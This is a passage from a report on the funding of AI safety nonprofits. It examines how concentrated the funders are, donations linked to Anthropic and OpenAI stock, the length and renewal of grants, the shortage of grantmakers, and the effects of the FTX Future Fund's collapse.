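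A nonprofit might therefore do best to rely on one funder while it grows and find others later. *Exploring the Nexus of Nonprofit Financial Stability and Financial Growth* found that the nonprofits that managed both growth and stability tended to be older and larger, which fits this idea. The risky period would be the years before a nonprofit finds other funders, which is when early employees join.

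William Foster, who co-wrote the 2007 study, told SSIR that the first 5 or 10% of diversification matters most. That seems too optimistic for a research group with one large funder. If a funder providing 90% of the budget leaves, the other 10% makes a three-month reserve last about ten days longer. A small second funder is more useful if it could become a large one.

### When most of the budget is salaries

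The same fall in revenue probably leads to more job losses at a research group than at a typical charity, because a research group spends most of its money on people and has less else to cut. A food bank that loses a donor can hand out less food. If a research group of 20 loses a fifth of its income and has no reserves, it has to cut about four jobs or reduce everyone's pay.

The survival data can't show how much more. Lu and colleagues measure spending on compensation, but they took the figure from the Form 990 line for officers and key employees, and it averages only 5.3% of total spending. The nonprofits in their sample also get their money differently from AI safety nonprofits, with service fees supplying more than half the revenue in 57% of the yearly records.

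To diversify in the sense these studies mean, an AI safety nonprofit would need fees or investment income, not just another foundation. Some can sell research or testing to AI companies. That income would depend less on philanthropy, but a group that criticises those companies or evaluates their models might not want to rely on them. The companies might also buy less at the same time as donations fall, since some AI safety donors made their fortunes in technology.

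Studies of revenue and survival also miss much of what employees care about. A nonprofit that shrinks from 20 staff to eight counts as a survivor if it keeps filing its returns. One that merges into a larger nonprofit and stops filing can count as dissolved even if everyone keeps their job. None of these studies measured layoffs, or whether people looked at a nonprofit's funders before deciding to apply.

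## How much of the money comes from a few funders: the grant records

The studies of American charities counted types of revenue rather than funders. In AI safety, funders can be counted, at least roughly, because the larger ones publish most of their grants or announce yearly totals.

### From $9 million to half a billion

Donors spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a guide with figures up to 2024. In 2023, three of the main grant programmes together spent about $80 million. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent $46 million of that (57%), SFF spent $30 million and LTFF spent $4.3 million.

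Two years later Coefficient gave about $400 million, nearly nine times its earlier amount, while SFF gave about $35 million. So as the field grew, it came to depend more on its largest funder. The FTX Future Fund was another large source in 2022, with about $32 million in AI safety grants by the *Overview's* estimate, until FTX went bankrupt that November.

The 57% is a rough figure. Open Philanthropy often recorded a multi-year grant in the year it began, such as $11 million over five years to a Berkeley research centre in 2021, so its share varied widely from year to year. The 2025 figure also uses a wider definition, adding up Coefficient's public grants from two funds, one of which supports work on global catastrophic risks in general. Still, the wider definition is unlikely to explain a ninefold increase.

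All of this money is recent. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and Coefficient alone plans to add more than $1 billion this year.

### Coefficient's share in 2025 and 2026

The table combines the funders' published totals with estimates made in mid-2026. Four names in it are new to this report. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse and cooperation between AI systems, among other things. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools several donors' money for urgent grants. Manifund is an open platform on which individual "regrantors" give away small budgets. Lightcone Commons is a 2026 programme that uses SFF's evaluation method.

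| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected 2026, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| SFF | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 20 | 1% |
| AISTOF | 10 | 2% | no estimate | |
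| Manifund | 6 | 1% | 6 | under 1% |
| LTFF | 3 | 1% | no estimate | |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 4 | under 1% |
| Total | 554 | | 1,780 | |

The Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares, works for funders just as it does for types of revenue. For 2025 it is

(400² + 60² + 35² + 30² + 10² + 10² + 6² + 3²) / 554² = 165,970 / 306,916 = 0.54.

The same sum for 2026 gives 0.38. Two funders of equal size would score 0.5 and three would score 0.33, so the field went from slightly more concentrated than it would be with two equal funders to a level between two and three. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 0.18 is highly concentrated.

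The improvement is only among the largest funders. The top three supplied 89% of the money in 2025 and should supply 90% in 2026, so smaller funders matter less than they did. A nonprofit that needs several million dollars a year may have one or two more funders to ask.

Even that improvement depends on two guesses. Longview's website showed its total rising from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, and the $350 million estimate assumes that it continues at the same pace until December. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants by the middle of the year and planned $1 billion across all its causes, so $250 million for AI safety is a reasonable guess. That figure also depends on a broad definition of AI safety, since the Foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. If Longview gave nothing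 more after June and the OpenAI Foundation were excluded, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 74% and the index 0.57, both slightly higher than in 2025.

Two other problems make less difference. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient has supported BlueDot, AISTOF has made grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons started with money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and LTFF. But leaving out Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot would raise Coefficient's 2026 share by only one percentage point. Coefficient also doesn't publish all its grants. If the unpublished ones came to another $100 million for AI safety in 2025, its share that year was 76% rather than 72%, and the index was 0.60.

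The table leaves out governments, the AI companies' own safety teams and people who give directly to nonprofits. Direct gifts are usually small, but a few have been very large. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, according to the *Overview*. That was more than all the funders in the table together gave in 2025. Government money isn't always independent of the big philanthropies. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme of AI safety research for 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of it.

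### Donors, grantmakers and the people who decide

The index counts each grantmaking body as one funder, even if it has many donors or shares a donor with other bodies. Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Tallinn finances SFF and part of Lightcone Commons. Longview, by contrast, mostly advises other rich people. If its $350 million came from ten equal donors, the 2026 index would fall from 0.38 to 0.34, still above the score for three equal funders. The change is small because one couple's fortune supplies more than half the total.

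Grant decisions are a little less concentrated than the money. Coefficient has about 70 staff working on AI safety, while Longview has 13 and none of the others has more than eight, and two of Coefficient's grantmakers may well disagree about a proposal. But their disagreement doesn't help a nonprofit very much, because it normally deals with one grantmaker and can't go to another after a refusal.

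Funding looks much less concentrated when measured by the number of grants instead of dollars. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, slightly more than Coefficient's 226. But Manifund's grants averaged about $26,000, which wouldn't cover two months of a $180,000 salary, while Coefficient's averaged about $1.8 million. SFF made 89 grants averaging about $390,000, enough to pay two experienced engineers for a year with a little left for computing. An organisation that wants to hire five experienced practitioners therefore has few funders to ask, even though a newcomer who wants to try a project has many.

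The most important question for staff is whether other funders could replace the main one if it left. In 2025, the others would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did to make up for losing Coefficient. On the 2026 estimates, that falls to 2.3 times as much, but they still could not increase their giving by that much in a few months.

### How much one nonprofit depends on one funder

A funder's share of the field's money can differ from its share of a particular nonprofit's income. Suppose Coefficient supplies 60% of the money in a field of ten equal-sized nonprofits. It might pay 60% of the costs of all ten, or all the costs of six and nothing to the other four. The index would be the same in both cases if the other funders gave the same amounts. But if Coefficient stopped giving, all ten would face deep cuts in the first case, while in the second six would probably close and four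 would carry on as before. In the second case, someone choosing an employer could avoid the risk by picking one of the four that Coefficient doesn't fund.

Nonprofits vary in how much they depend on a single funder. Coefficient supplied about 96% of the money on Epoch AI's donor list and is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, but FAR.AI has several large supporters. LTFF got about 40% of its income from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and about half from direct donations, according to the *Overview*. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for much of LTFF's grants that year, though an independent researcher on one of those grants might have thought of LTFF as an alternative to Open Philanthropy.

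These figures cover only a few organisations, and outsiders can't easily add to them. The public copy of an American charity's tax return normally leaves out its donors' names, and Coefficient's grant list shows what it gave but not the rest of the recipient's income. If grants were the nonprofits' only income, their average dependence on Coefficient, weighted by budget, would equal Coefficient's share of the field's funding, or about 56% on the 2026 estimates. A large nonprofit like Epoch is far above that average, so others must be below it. An applicant can ask whether the nonprofit offering the job is above or below the average.

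### The new money from AI companies

Much larger sums may be on the way. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its founders and employees have promised a large part of their stock to charity. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns a big stake in OpenAI. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that wealth from the leading AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Even 1% of that would be $370 million a year, more than twice what all funders except Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 combined.

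At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, the main sources looked like this:

| Source | Approximate value | What has happened so far | Share for AI safety nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company has put in the shares but given no timetable for grants | None announced |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares, with the company's match | $70 billion | Many employees can't give most of their shares until spring 2027 | Each donor decides |
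| Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $118 billion | The founders may withdraw it, and have not settled amounts or recipients | None announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $1 billion of commitments approved in eight months, with several hundred million dollars paid | Part of one programme |

Anthropic gave the Public Benefit Fund 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says its AI safety research will stay inside the company because it also has commercial value. The paper suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or send money directly to groups of people, and gives the effect of AI on jobs as an example. Nothing prevents the fund from supporting AI safety nonprofits, but Anthropic hasn't said it will.

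According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each share pledged by newer employees. With 5,300 employees, that means roughly 2,600 donors, with an average of more than $25 million each including the match. Early employees presumably account for most of the money.

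These people could make the field's donors much more varied, but few can do so yet. Lock-up agreements, which stop insiders from selling soon after a flotation, last up to 180 days for most holders and may end sooner, after the results for the first quarter of 2027. Some shares are released earlier. Current and former staff, and directors other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Further batches of 303 million to 353 million shares follow on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, but only some belong to people who plan to give them away. Shares given to a donor-advised fund may stay there for years, because the law sets no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

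Anthropic's seven founders made the largest pledge and have the weakest obligation to honour it. The company's filing calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Their lock-up can last a year, though some shares may be released after about six months. On 26 October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at the last private share price. Three weeks later, it was worth $112 billion at the flotation price, although the founders had not pledged any more.

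**The OpenAI Foundation** is already making grants, although slowly for its size. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, and it gave away about $41 million that year, or about 0.02% of those assets, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has since sped up, with $1 billion approved and several hundred million paid, according to the Chinese-language report IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The Foundation's website lists AI resilience as one of three initial priorities, alongside life sciences and work with communities. A good deal of the money goes to causes other than AI resilience. In October the Foundation gave $50 million to 163 local nonprofits working in community services, the arts and journalism, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting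 Communities* (2026).

Anthropic's other gifts show a similar pattern. Canelakes reports that it has committed $200 million to research and action on AI and jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. The first $500,000 of that $50 million has gone to food, shelter and toy charities. The commitment closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, but this is political spending rather than charity. A nonprofit planning its 2027 payroll in December 2026 can't responsibly count on any of the larger sums.

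### Salaries that depend on AI share prices

TechCrunch estimated that the Public Benefit Fund and the employees' matched gifts were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. Two trading days later, at $87.64, the same shares were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion drop is about twelve times what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026. A rise could have an even larger effect, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for each 50% increase in value. If the shares rose 42%, from $87.64 to $124.50, and the board added the 2%, the fund would be worth about $148 billion, double its November value.

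Two thousand Anthropic employees may disagree about which nonprofits deserve money, so the people deciding would be far more varied than today. But nearly all of them would be giving away the same stock, so a fall in its price would reduce what they could give all at once, as if they were a single funder. Donors can limit this risk by giving shares early and letting the charity or donor-advised fund sell them, since cash doesn't fall with the market, but they can't do this during a lock-up.

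A crash in AI shares would also make it harder for engineers to go back to industry, because AI companies would probably be cutting jobs just as nonprofits lost their donations.

Funding linked to AI companies also raises a question of independence, because some AI safety nonprofits test these companies' models, report on their conduct or campaign for laws that would cost them money. A damaging report about Anthropic could reduce the value of its staff's donations, including any to the organisation that wrote the report. The OpenAI Foundation is tied even more closely to OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) points out that the foundation has the power to appoint the company's board. A nonprofit that took the foundation's money to evaluate OpenAI's models would be funded by the company's controlling owner.

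Even without threats from donors, managers can guess what would annoy a funder and avoid it. Some organisations already ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient would think of a plan. Coefficient is also not entirely separate from Anthropic. According to Pollard, Moskovitz was an early investor, and he and Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. The stake's charitable value still depends on Anthropic's share price.

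The new money would make jobs at a nonprofit with such funders more secure, but some engineers might still refuse them because they doubt that the nonprofit can criticise the companies freely.

### One large funder or several

If the new donors doubled the size of Coefficient and the other funders stayed at their 2026 levels, Coefficient would have 72% of the field's funding and the index would be 0.54, the same as in 2025. If they instead created a second grantmaker the size of Coefficient, each would have 36% and the index would be 0.28. Both options add the same amount of money, so the choice depends on whether grantees and the field do better with a second set of people making decisions.

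The most direct argument for a second grantmaker is that a nonprofit could survive a mistaken refusal from the first. Every grantmaker has limited time, and has blind spots that colleagues in the same office tend to share. If one funder suffers a scandal or loses wealth, separate funders can keep making grants. They can also specialise, which is useful because the process that suits a $100 million grant is usually too slow for a $100,000 one. A dominant funder also influences which projects people propose, because founders learn what it likes.

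Another argument is that talented people would rather join a field with several independent funders than one with a single funder and a party line. This could help explain why experienced practitioners stay away, but it is only a guess so far. People who advise donors or run smaller funds make some of these arguments, and they would benefit if donors agreed.

The strongest objection is the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several funders can make a project happen, the most optimistic funder decides whether it does. Suppose the funders judge independently, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project and a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one.

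| Number of funders | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that nobody funds the good project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 15 | 54% | almost 0% |

Going from one funder to three removes most of the risk that the good project goes unfunded. Having fifteen adds very little protection and makes the harmful project more likely than not to find a backer. Supporters of more funders reply that the available money could create fewer than fifteen funders of Coefficient's size, that these could compare notes, and that a single funder has no other funder to correct its mistakes. All of that is true, but comparing notes also has a drawback, because the more the funders defer to one another, the less likely a nonprofit turned down by one is to be funded by another. Two or three large funders who talk but decide separately seem a better aim than fifteen.

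Creating new foundations raises practical problems. They would probably hire experienced grantmakers away from existing foundations, which are already short of them. If everyone comes from the same small community, separate foundations may also reach the same conclusions. New teams would make worse grants at first, and two funders may pay for the same work without realising it. Recruiting from outside the field would partly solve the staffing problem, and donors can avoid some of the start-up trouble by expanding grantmakers that already give out tens of millions of dollars a year.

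In October 2025, Coefficient appealed for more AI safety funders. It estimated that it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was funding. If that estimate is right, Good Ventures isn't funding some very good projects, for reasons other than their quality. Pollard reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that Coefficient might grow a lot but that he didn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role, though on the 2026 estimates it still supplies more than half the money.

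Donors who combine their fortunes may also separate them later. In 2006, Warren Buffett promised most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building a rival to it. He later excluded the foundation from his estate plans, and in 2026 he left it out of his mid-year gifts for the first time. That pledge lasted nearly twenty years, much longer than most AI safety nonprofits have existed. Anthropic's founders have yet to choose their first recipients, so a nonprofit whose main grant ends in 2027 will probably have to look for its second funder among those already making grants.

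## How long grants last and how they are renewed

Coefficient Giving's larger grants to AI safety nonprofits now tend to last two or three years. The examples below come from Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI*, the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025), and Longterm Wiki's copies of the funder's database entries, *FAR.AI* and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

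| Recipient | Purpose | Date | Amount | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | More researchers and a governance team | September 2025 | $28.7 million | 3 years | $9.6 million |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | General support for a think tank | 2025 | $11.5 million | 2 years | $5.8 million |
| FAR.AI | Events and outreach | April 2024 | $1.8 million | 2 years | $900,000 |
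| FAR.AI | Shared office | 2024 | $1.7 million | 3 years | $570,000 |
| Two Canadian professors | Research on safer AI agents | December 2025 | $412,500 | 2 years | $206,000 |

Five grants are too few for a meaningful average, but Epoch AI's three-year grant and Redwood Research's two-year grant fit the same pattern. Newcomers may get shorter grants. Coefficient's call for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to *Request for Proposals*.

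Coefficient also adds money before an earlier grant has run out. FAR.AI's three-year award came five months after another one, and the think tank had received its previous grant in April 2024. A strong organisation may therefore rarely come close to running out of money, even if each grant looks short.

Awards from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have no stated length. SFF's 2025 list gives an amount and a purpose, nearly always "general support", so how long the money lasts depends on how fast the recipient spends it. For example, the $258,000 that SFF recommended for John Wentworth's research could cover one year or two, depending on whether he hires anyone. Past grantees have to apply again, and the evaluators change each round. In 2025, one group of evaluators recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, while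 another recommended $46,000. The groups may have disagreed less than these amounts suggest, because SFF's method reduces what one group gives if another has already covered the need.

About $9.7 million (28%) of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give too. Of the $1,014,000 recommended for PIBBSS, a research organisation, $994,000 was a matching pledge, so PIBBSS could count on only $20,000 until other donors gave.

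Individuals have usually had the shortest grants. Around 2023, grants of about 12 months were normal even for very capable people, while the largest organisations seemed to get Open Philanthropy money for two to four years at a time. LTFF made many of the grants to individuals before it closed. A typical grant from its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, would pay a $180,000 salary for ten months at most.

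Funders make some grants without planning to renew them. Open Philanthropy's career development and transition programme paid for people at any career stage to study, do unpaid internships or explore a new career. These grants were one-off by default and mostly lasted less than a year, with PhD funding the main exception. When the programme funded independent research, its staff sometimes told the recipient that a renewal was unlikely. Staff guessed that most recipients found paid work within a year. A practitioner who leaves a company on nine months of such funding is relying on an employer in the field to hire them before it ends.

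### A one-year grant, month by month

For its 2026 funding round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) set an application deadline of 22 April, planned to announce its recommendations in September and expected to pay before the end of December. A small nonprofit with no reserves that had received a one-year grant on 1 November 2025 would have had to apply less than six months into that grant, and its money could have run out up to two months before SFF paid. To be sure of a place in the round, it would also have needed a Speculation Grant, a small early payment that SFF approves separately.

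| Date | Months of money left | Where the application stands | What the director can promise staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2025 | 12 | Not yet written | Pay until the end of October 2026 |
| 22 April 2026 | Just over 6 | Deadline | The same |
| 6 May | Just under 6 | Last day to qualify with a Speculation Grant | Perhaps a few more weeks of pay |
| September | 1 to 2 | SFF announces its recommendations | New money is likely, or the jobs end in October |
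| 31 October | 0 | SFF may not have paid yet | Nothing beyond any Speculation Grant |
| 31 December | 0 for two months | Latest date SFF expects to pay | Pay resumes |

By the April deadline, the nonprofit has had the money for less than six months. If it spent two months hiring and a few weeks writing the application, the evaluators see about three months of work. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that they received more than 200 applications in 2026 and that each evaluator was supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round. That is about nine minutes per application, although Mowshowitz says he consistently spends more.

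Staff have to decide before September whether to look for other jobs. A researcher who expects a job search to take four months has to start by July to avoid a gap in pay. Some who look will find work, so the nonprofit can lose people even if SFF renews its funding.

If the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) turns the nonprofit down, staff get a month or two of warning. The director may not learn why, because SFF (2026) gives no feedback to applicants it doesn't recommend. A nonprofit that misses the April deadline waits for the next round, and if that round follows a similar timetable, the money won't arrive until late 2027.

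Speculation Grants help with short funding gaps. SFF considers them all year, and most organisations get the money within a month of approval, though checks by a donor-advised fund can add one to three months. Many of the grants on the 2025 list were between $20,000 and $100,000, which would cover about two and a half weeks to three months of costs for a nonprofit that spends $400,000 a year.

Individuals have had less predictable waits. LTFF's median response time in 2023 was about four weeks, but some applicants waited much longer. That year the fund was unsure of its own income and put on hold the lowest-ranked grants that had passed its bar, about 40% of them. One applicant sent two emails over four months without a reply, and the fund apologised in the discussion under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. Another researcher misjudged how much money was available,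 applied late, was refused and had to stop safety research for a while.

Newer funders are trying to be faster. Lightcone Commons took applications until 23 August 2026 and planned to make its recommendations about two months later, compared with about five months at SFF. It hopes to run a round every three months (*Lightcone Commons*), which would mean that an applicant who misses one deadline loses only a few months. The Foresight Institute's *AI Safety* programme reviews applications every quarter. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund says it wants to respond quickly but gives no target, and warns that the first few months will be slower.

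A renewal can also fail because the funder has closed. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* reports that LTFF had about $3.7 million left when it closed and set aside three quarters of it for existing applications and other longtermist projects. It also forwarded most applications to Lightcone Commons if the applicants had agreed. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview closed its Emerging Challenges Fund around the same time. A researcher who had spent years earning one fund manager's trust may now have to start again with another.

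Staff on longer grants face renewal decisions less often, though each decision takes just as long. If uncertainty about renewal begins six months before the money runs out, staff on one-year grants spend half their time uncertain, compared with a sixth for staff on three-year grants.

### Why good organisations run short when funders have money

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient had more money for AI safety than its staff could investigate ways to spend. He expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and thought that if Coefficient hired one fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

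Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated grants for SFF, found this hard to reconcile with what he saw. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, including MATS and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He asked why Coefficient couldn't find such places if SFF's part-time evaluators could do so in a month or two.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient likes might still be short of money:

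- It is trying to find other funders, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- It could do something useful with more money, but Coefficient thinks other grants would achieve more.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't afford to look at every grantee again every few months.
- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion, and nobody has time to do it soon.

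A delayed renewal is the most direct threat to existing salaries. In the other cases the organisation may only be unable to grow, although a funder can also decide at renewal that there are now better uses for the money. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart. An engineer who sees a nonprofit asking for donations may conclude that its jobs are at risk, even if the nonprofit has two years of funding and wants to depend less on Coefficient. Julia Wise pointed out in the replies to Muehlhauser that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

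Coefficient may have enough grantmakers for renewals alone. According to figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it made 226 grants in 2025, or about three for each of its AI safety staff. If only half of those staff investigate grants, each handles six or seven a year. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, made a similar calculation for the whole field, guessing that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 were full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten staff, that is about three organisations per grantmaker, and he expected many renewals to need little review.

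A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that some renewals go through very quickly. Others take longer because grantmakers use them to discuss plans, help with important hires or encourage a grantee to expand. But much of the staff's time now goes into creating new organisations. They choose a gap in the field, look for a founder and help the group get started, which takes far more work per dollar than answering an application. Coefficient closed its call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this.

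Coefficient could clear more of the renewal queue by starting fewer new organisations. Whether it should do so depends on how well the new ones perform. Muehlhauser reported strong success so far, but Aaron Scher, also in the replies, wanted much more evidence because almost every organisation thinks it needs more staff.

Hiring has been slow despite plenty of interest. Coefficient extended its spring deadline because it had too few applications, but according to a rejection email that one applicant later posted, more than 1,500 people had applied. Muehlhauser says that some recent graduates have done very well as grantmakers, but that Coefficient needs experienced managers before it can take on many more. Coefficient also leaves positions unfilled if nobody meets its standard. Several commenters thought the standard must be too high if the alternative was leaving millions of dollars unspent.

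Funders could also shorten the queue by investigating less. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient, thought in June 2026 that AI safety funders were already demanding less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. Renewals seem a good place to start, because the funder has already seen the grantee's work.

### Should grants be longer?

One argument for longer grants is that they help people who have to plan around children or a mortgage. Grantmakers, who usually have permanent jobs themselves, can overlook this. Longer grants also help organisations plan, and grantmakers and grantees spend less time on applications. If Coefficient renewed all 226 of its grants, it would have to consider 226 renewals a year with one-year grants, 113 with two-year grants and about 75 with three-year grants.

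Longer grants may also add little to what funders spend. Some grantees have applied every year and never been refused, so a funder that gave them three years of funding at once would mostly be promising money it was going to give anyway. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says the organisation's new funding lets it attract researchers with "competitive, long-term positions", which would be hard to offer on one year's funding.

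The main argument against multi-year grants is that they tie up money that could go to someone better. Suppose a funder has $300,000 and a researcher costs $100,000 a year. A three-year grant commits all of it, while a one-year grant lets the funder switch to someone else later. If each year there is a 20% chance of finding someone whose work is worth 50% more, the freedom to switch adds 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, to the expected value of a year's funding. But if each renewal takes the researcher a month, about 8% of the year's work is lost. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, even before counting researchers who leave because the funding is insecure.

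These figures are invented, and the 10% gain depends on the funder having to choose between the two people. A funder with plenty of money can keep the researcher and pay the newcomer too. The argument was therefore much stronger for LTFF in 2023 than it is for Coefficient in 2026, which is shorter of staff time than of money and would save staff time by making longer grants.

Smaller funds often can't make long commitments. LTFF and Manifund generally raised money to spend over the following year, and donors complained if they held it for longer. The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million, enough for ten one-year grants of $100,000 or three three-year grants at $100,000 a year. A fund set up to try out many new people would have good reason to choose the one-year grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism's programme for local community builders briefly offered two-year renewals,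 but dropped them when its own funding became uncertain.

AI also changes so quickly that a research plan from 2026 may look pointless in 2028. This is a better argument against restricted grants than against long ones, since an organisation with three years of general support can change its plans. Individuals with grants find this harder, because they often feel bound to finish the project they proposed.

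Some opponents of long grants also think job security makes people less productive, and cite government offices and tenured professors as examples. Supporters reply that research links job insecurity to worse health and lower productivity. Government offices differ from start-ups in so many ways that comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of job security.

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of academic researchers, found that they valued more money far more than more time to spend it. It also suggests that a grant's design affects who applies more than how recipients work. If that applies to AI safety, longer grants might do little for the output of people already in the field but still attract different applicants, which is what nonprofits hoping to hire experienced practitioners need. Independent researchers would probably value an extra year more than the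 survey's respondents did because, unlike professors, they usually lose their jobs when a grant ends.

A one-year grant paid in advance guarantees more than most American company jobs do, yet many people still prefer the company job. This suggests that they care more about whether their income continues by default than about the legal length of the contract. A company job continues unless someone decides to end it, while a researcher on a one-year grant has to make the case for their own job every year.

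### Ways to soften the end of a grant

A funder could copy that feature of employment by making a long grant that either side can end with notice. With six months' notice, the researcher would always have at least six months of income ahead. On a one-year grant, guaranteed income falls from twelve months to zero, an average of six. The funder would commit about the same amount on average, but the researcher would never reach the last month without knowing whether the funding would continue.

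Monthly payments that continue by default are a looser version of the same idea. The funder and grantee agree roughly what the work should produce, and the grantee sends regular updates instead of a yearly application. With frequent contact, both would notice problems early. It would also take a lot of grantmakers' time, so it could lengthen the queue at Coefficient unless the updates were very short.

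Tapering grants limit the damage when a funder decides not to renew. A funder that gives $1 million for one year might automatically give $200,000 for the next. If the organisation found no other money, the $200,000 would pay all its staff for 2.4 months or a fifth of them for a year. That is less useful than a renewal, but staff could look for new jobs while still being paid, and the funder would set aside only a fifth as much as for a full second year.

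Bridge loans can cover the gap when a grant is paid late. In 2023, one applicant to Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme built on SFF's method, heard within a week that a small grant had been approved but was still waiting for the cheque two months later. The organisers offered advances to people who needed them. A lender could do this routinely and charge funders a fee, which might encourage them to pay on time. Lending before the funder has decided is riskier, because if the funder refuses, the organisation has lost its income and is also in debt.

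Funders could also tell grantees how likely a renewal is. Lightspeed's organiser was willing to give applicants estimates, some above 95%. The small nonprofit applying to SFF would still have almost six months of money if it got an estimate in May. Its staff could reasonably wait for September if the estimate was 95%, or start looking for other jobs straight away if it was 40%.

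## What the collapse of the FTX Future Fund did

The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 and stopped paying all its grantees at once, however good their work was. This makes its effects easier to interpret than usual, because when a nonprofit loses a grant, outsiders can rarely tell whether the funder ran short of money or thought badly of the work. Economists call this kind of accident a natural experiment, but this one is imperfect because technology shares and cryptocurrencies also fell in 2022 and more people were looking for AI safety money. FTX therefore didn't cause everything that went wrong in the following year.

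### Eight months of quick money

The fund opened at the end of February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion, according to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). More than 1,700 people applied during its three-week open call, and the fund gave money to 69 of them. It also gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and its staff usually approved their grants within 72 hours, as FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that June.

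More than 30 of the regrants, worth between $1,450 and $175,000 each, helped individuals train or change careers. The largest went to a law graduate who also had an offer from a law firm. The fund approved his grant within 24 hours, and he turned down the firm to work on biosecurity.

The open call did less to attract outsiders. The staff had hoped that technology founders who cared about these risks would apply once the money was easy to get. Most of the applications they liked came from people already working in the fund's areas or in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. This is weak evidence that something other than a lack of money kept outsiders away. It is weak because a fund only a few weeks old could offer them money but little security.

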